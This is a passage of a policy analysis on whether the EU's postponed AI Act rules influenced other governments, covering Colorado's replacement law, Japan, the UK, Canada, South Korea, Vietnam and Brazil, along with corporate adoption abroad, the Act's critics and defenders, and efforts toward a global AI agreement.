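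Colorado's AI Act was repealed before it took effect, as Levi and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden describe in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Industry opposed it from the start. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that singled out the Colorado law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement law that avoids the terms "AI" and "high-risk" in its key definitions and drops the duties on discrimination.

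The new law still gives people some useful rights. An employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to review the decision.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that Colorado's replacement for its AI Act starts on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. A rejected applicant in Denver could then demand an explanation under an AI-related law eleven months before a rejected applicant in Paris could. But unlike the EU's postponed duties, the Colorado law doesn't require anyone to test the tool used to assess applicants for bias.

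### Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada

Other rich democracies chose lighter approaches before the EU postponed any of its rules. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that mainly promotes research and use. Officials can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but cannot fine them.

In 2023 the UK asked its existing regulators to apply five broad principles instead of passing a general AI law. In July 2024 a new government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. The promised rules would cover only a small part of what the AI Act regulates.

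Canada came closest to the EU's approach. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was about to resign, had Parliament suspended. Mark Carney's government then emphasised AI's economic benefits more than its regulation.

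### Did the EU's delay influence anyone?

*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, warned that the postponement would damage the EU's credibility and that other countries might choose different approaches. According to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, made a similar point about the constant talk of rewriting the law. These fears are reasonable, but the dates give them little support so far. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025.

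| Place | Decision | Timing | Better-supported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Before the proposal | Trudeau's resignation and the suspension of Parliament |
| United Kingdom | Put off its AI bill from early 2025 | Before | A wish to stay close to the Trump administration, as the Guardian reported |
| Japan | Passed a law without fines in May 2025 | Before | A policy of promoting AI |
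| South Korea | Kept its start date but deferred fines in September 2025 | Before | Calls for a moratorium and a policy of minimum regulation |
| Vietnam | Passed its law in December 2025 | Three weeks after | A plan to develop its own AI industry under state control |
| Brazil | Missed its planned vote in May 2026 | After | Talks between the two chambers, then elections |
| Colorado | Repealed its act in May 2026 | After | Industry opposition, xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure |

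South Korea is a partial exception, because European companies were already campaigning for a pause when it decided to keep its AI rules in place. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*, reported that the government refused domestic calls to suspend them. The European campaign may have encouraged Korean companies to ask for a suspension, but the Korean government made its decision two months before the Commission did.

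If the EU's postponement influenced any country, it was most likely Brazil, whose bill follows the AI Act. The Chamber missed its vote on the bill in the same month that EU negotiators agreed on the postponement, and a deputy who wanted to wait could easily have cited the EU's delay. However, the recorded reasons for missing the vote are domestic and would probably have been enough on their own.

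American pressure makes the EU's influence harder to trace because it can push several governments in the same direction. If the US government presses both the EU and Colorado, both may loosen their rules without either following the other. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed its delay after resistance from large technology companies. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, who blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI.

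The delay could still have a slower effect on other countries. Governments that quietly decide against drafting a law may be the most likely to wait and see how the EU manages, but their decisions are hard to count because they involve no repeal or missed vote.

### What companies do outside Europe

The GDPR is an example of companies adopting EU rules worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58% of popular websites offered American users two of the GDPR's main rights, to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many multinationals found it simpler to use similar privacy standards everywhere, and the fines were large enough to get boards' attention.

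Some EU duties for general-purpose models spread beyond Europe almost automatically, because training a separate model for Europe would cost far more than the paperwork. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office has also tested the model its American customers use. A novelist in Toronto can also read the developer's public summary of its training data.

Showing that the EU caused the change is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the EU's Code of Practice, 16 companies promised to do the same. The Code is therefore partly a record of what leading companies already did or had promised to do. Since January 2026 California has also required large developers to publish such frameworks, and New York passed its own law in December 2025, according to eTrade for all, a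 trade information site. American companies now have domestic reasons to follow much of the Code.

The Code did affect debate outside Europe in one case. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers that had signed the Code as complying with the state's requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung described a similar route, in which companies already bound by EU rules lobby other governments to accept the same ones. OpenAI also had an interest in avoiding a second set of duties.

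There is also evidence against worldwide adoption. Companies have repeatedly launched products later in Europe, which is an easy way to treat it separately from other markets. In September 2024 Meta went further and excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama models that process images. Its dispute was mainly over data protection law, but a company could use the same kind of exclusion to avoid the AI Act. More than 30 companies had apparently not met even the basic copyright and transparency duties in the EU by August 2026, so they are unlikely to be applying them abroad.

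Labels on AI-generated content may spread more easily. A company that must mark images in the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China has little reason to remove the marks for everyone else. If labels do spread this way, the EU's rules would be one of several causes.

Sellers of hiring software and other high-risk AI systems had an international standard to follow before the EU published its own. The global standards body ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023, and companies can already get certificates for it. The EU's quality management standard came out in July 2026. A seller that wants to reassure customers in several countries may prefer the international certificate, even though holding it doesn't mean the seller is legally presumed to comply with the EU's rules.

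### A cautionary tale or a sound base?

In September 2026 the New York Times concluded that the Act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a "cautionary tale". The article, which drew on more than 20 interviews according to Uuk, pointed to the postponed high-risk rules and the shortage of staff and money for enforcement. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* mocks the AI Omnibus as a regulation whose only real purpose was to postpone another one, but the Omnibus also introduced new bans.

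Virkkunen disagrees, and at a conference that autumn she called the Act a strong basis for dealing with the problems of AI agents. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra considers the EU's risk-based model the most sustainable in the long run, because it provides ways to manage the dangers that AI developers themselves warn about. But he wants the EU to apply the Act effectively and keep it up to date.

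In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) responds to the related criticism that ChatGPT surprised legislators and proved that law cannot keep up. Uuk argues that the 2021 proposal deliberately regulated uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Neither Virkkunen nor Uuk is neutral, because Virkkunen is responsible for the law and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

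The two sides are partly talking about different things. The New York Times is right about how the EU has carried out the law, and the law's defenders have a fair case that its basic ideas are usable. Vietnam's parliament evidently found them usable, since it adopted many of them three weeks after the Commission proposed its delay. The adoption is weaker evidence that the ideas work, because neither Vietnam nor the EU has yet applied the high-risk duties to all the systems they are meant to cover.

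### A new push for a global agreement

The EU has also tried to spread its approach through diplomacy. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, as did the UK and the United States under President Biden. The treaty lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, so it is much weaker than the AI Act.

Recent efforts focus on the most capable models. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 16 September that the Commission president wanted to control how fast they are developed. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

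The main obstacle has been the US government. Trump has called AI's risks to human survival a "hoax", and he and China's president, Xi Jinping, ruled out regulation when they met in late September, according to Senado Notícias. Trump's plan to upgrade an American-led AI alliance has met resistance in Europe, Euronews reported in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

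The November midterm elections gave the EU some hope, as Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels was renewing its push for a global pact because it believed a weaker Trump might make one easier. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argued that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders.

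The elections may matter less than EU officials hope, because the president still negotiates treaties and Senate approval requires a two-thirds majority. On 19 November, just over two weeks after the vote, Trump again rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's position could help the EU, but an agreement without the United States would exclude the country where most of the leading developers are based.

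Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the campaign groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support it. The leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin that month. António Costa, who chairs their summits, stressed international cooperation and said they would return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

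The kind of body that Finland, Norway or Canada proposes would deal with the safety of advanced AI, which the AI Act covers in its chapter on general-purpose models. It would do little to spread the Act's rules on AI in hiring, credit or welfare decisions. Their spread still depends on other governments copying them and on companies finding it worthwhile to sell the European version of their products elsewhere.
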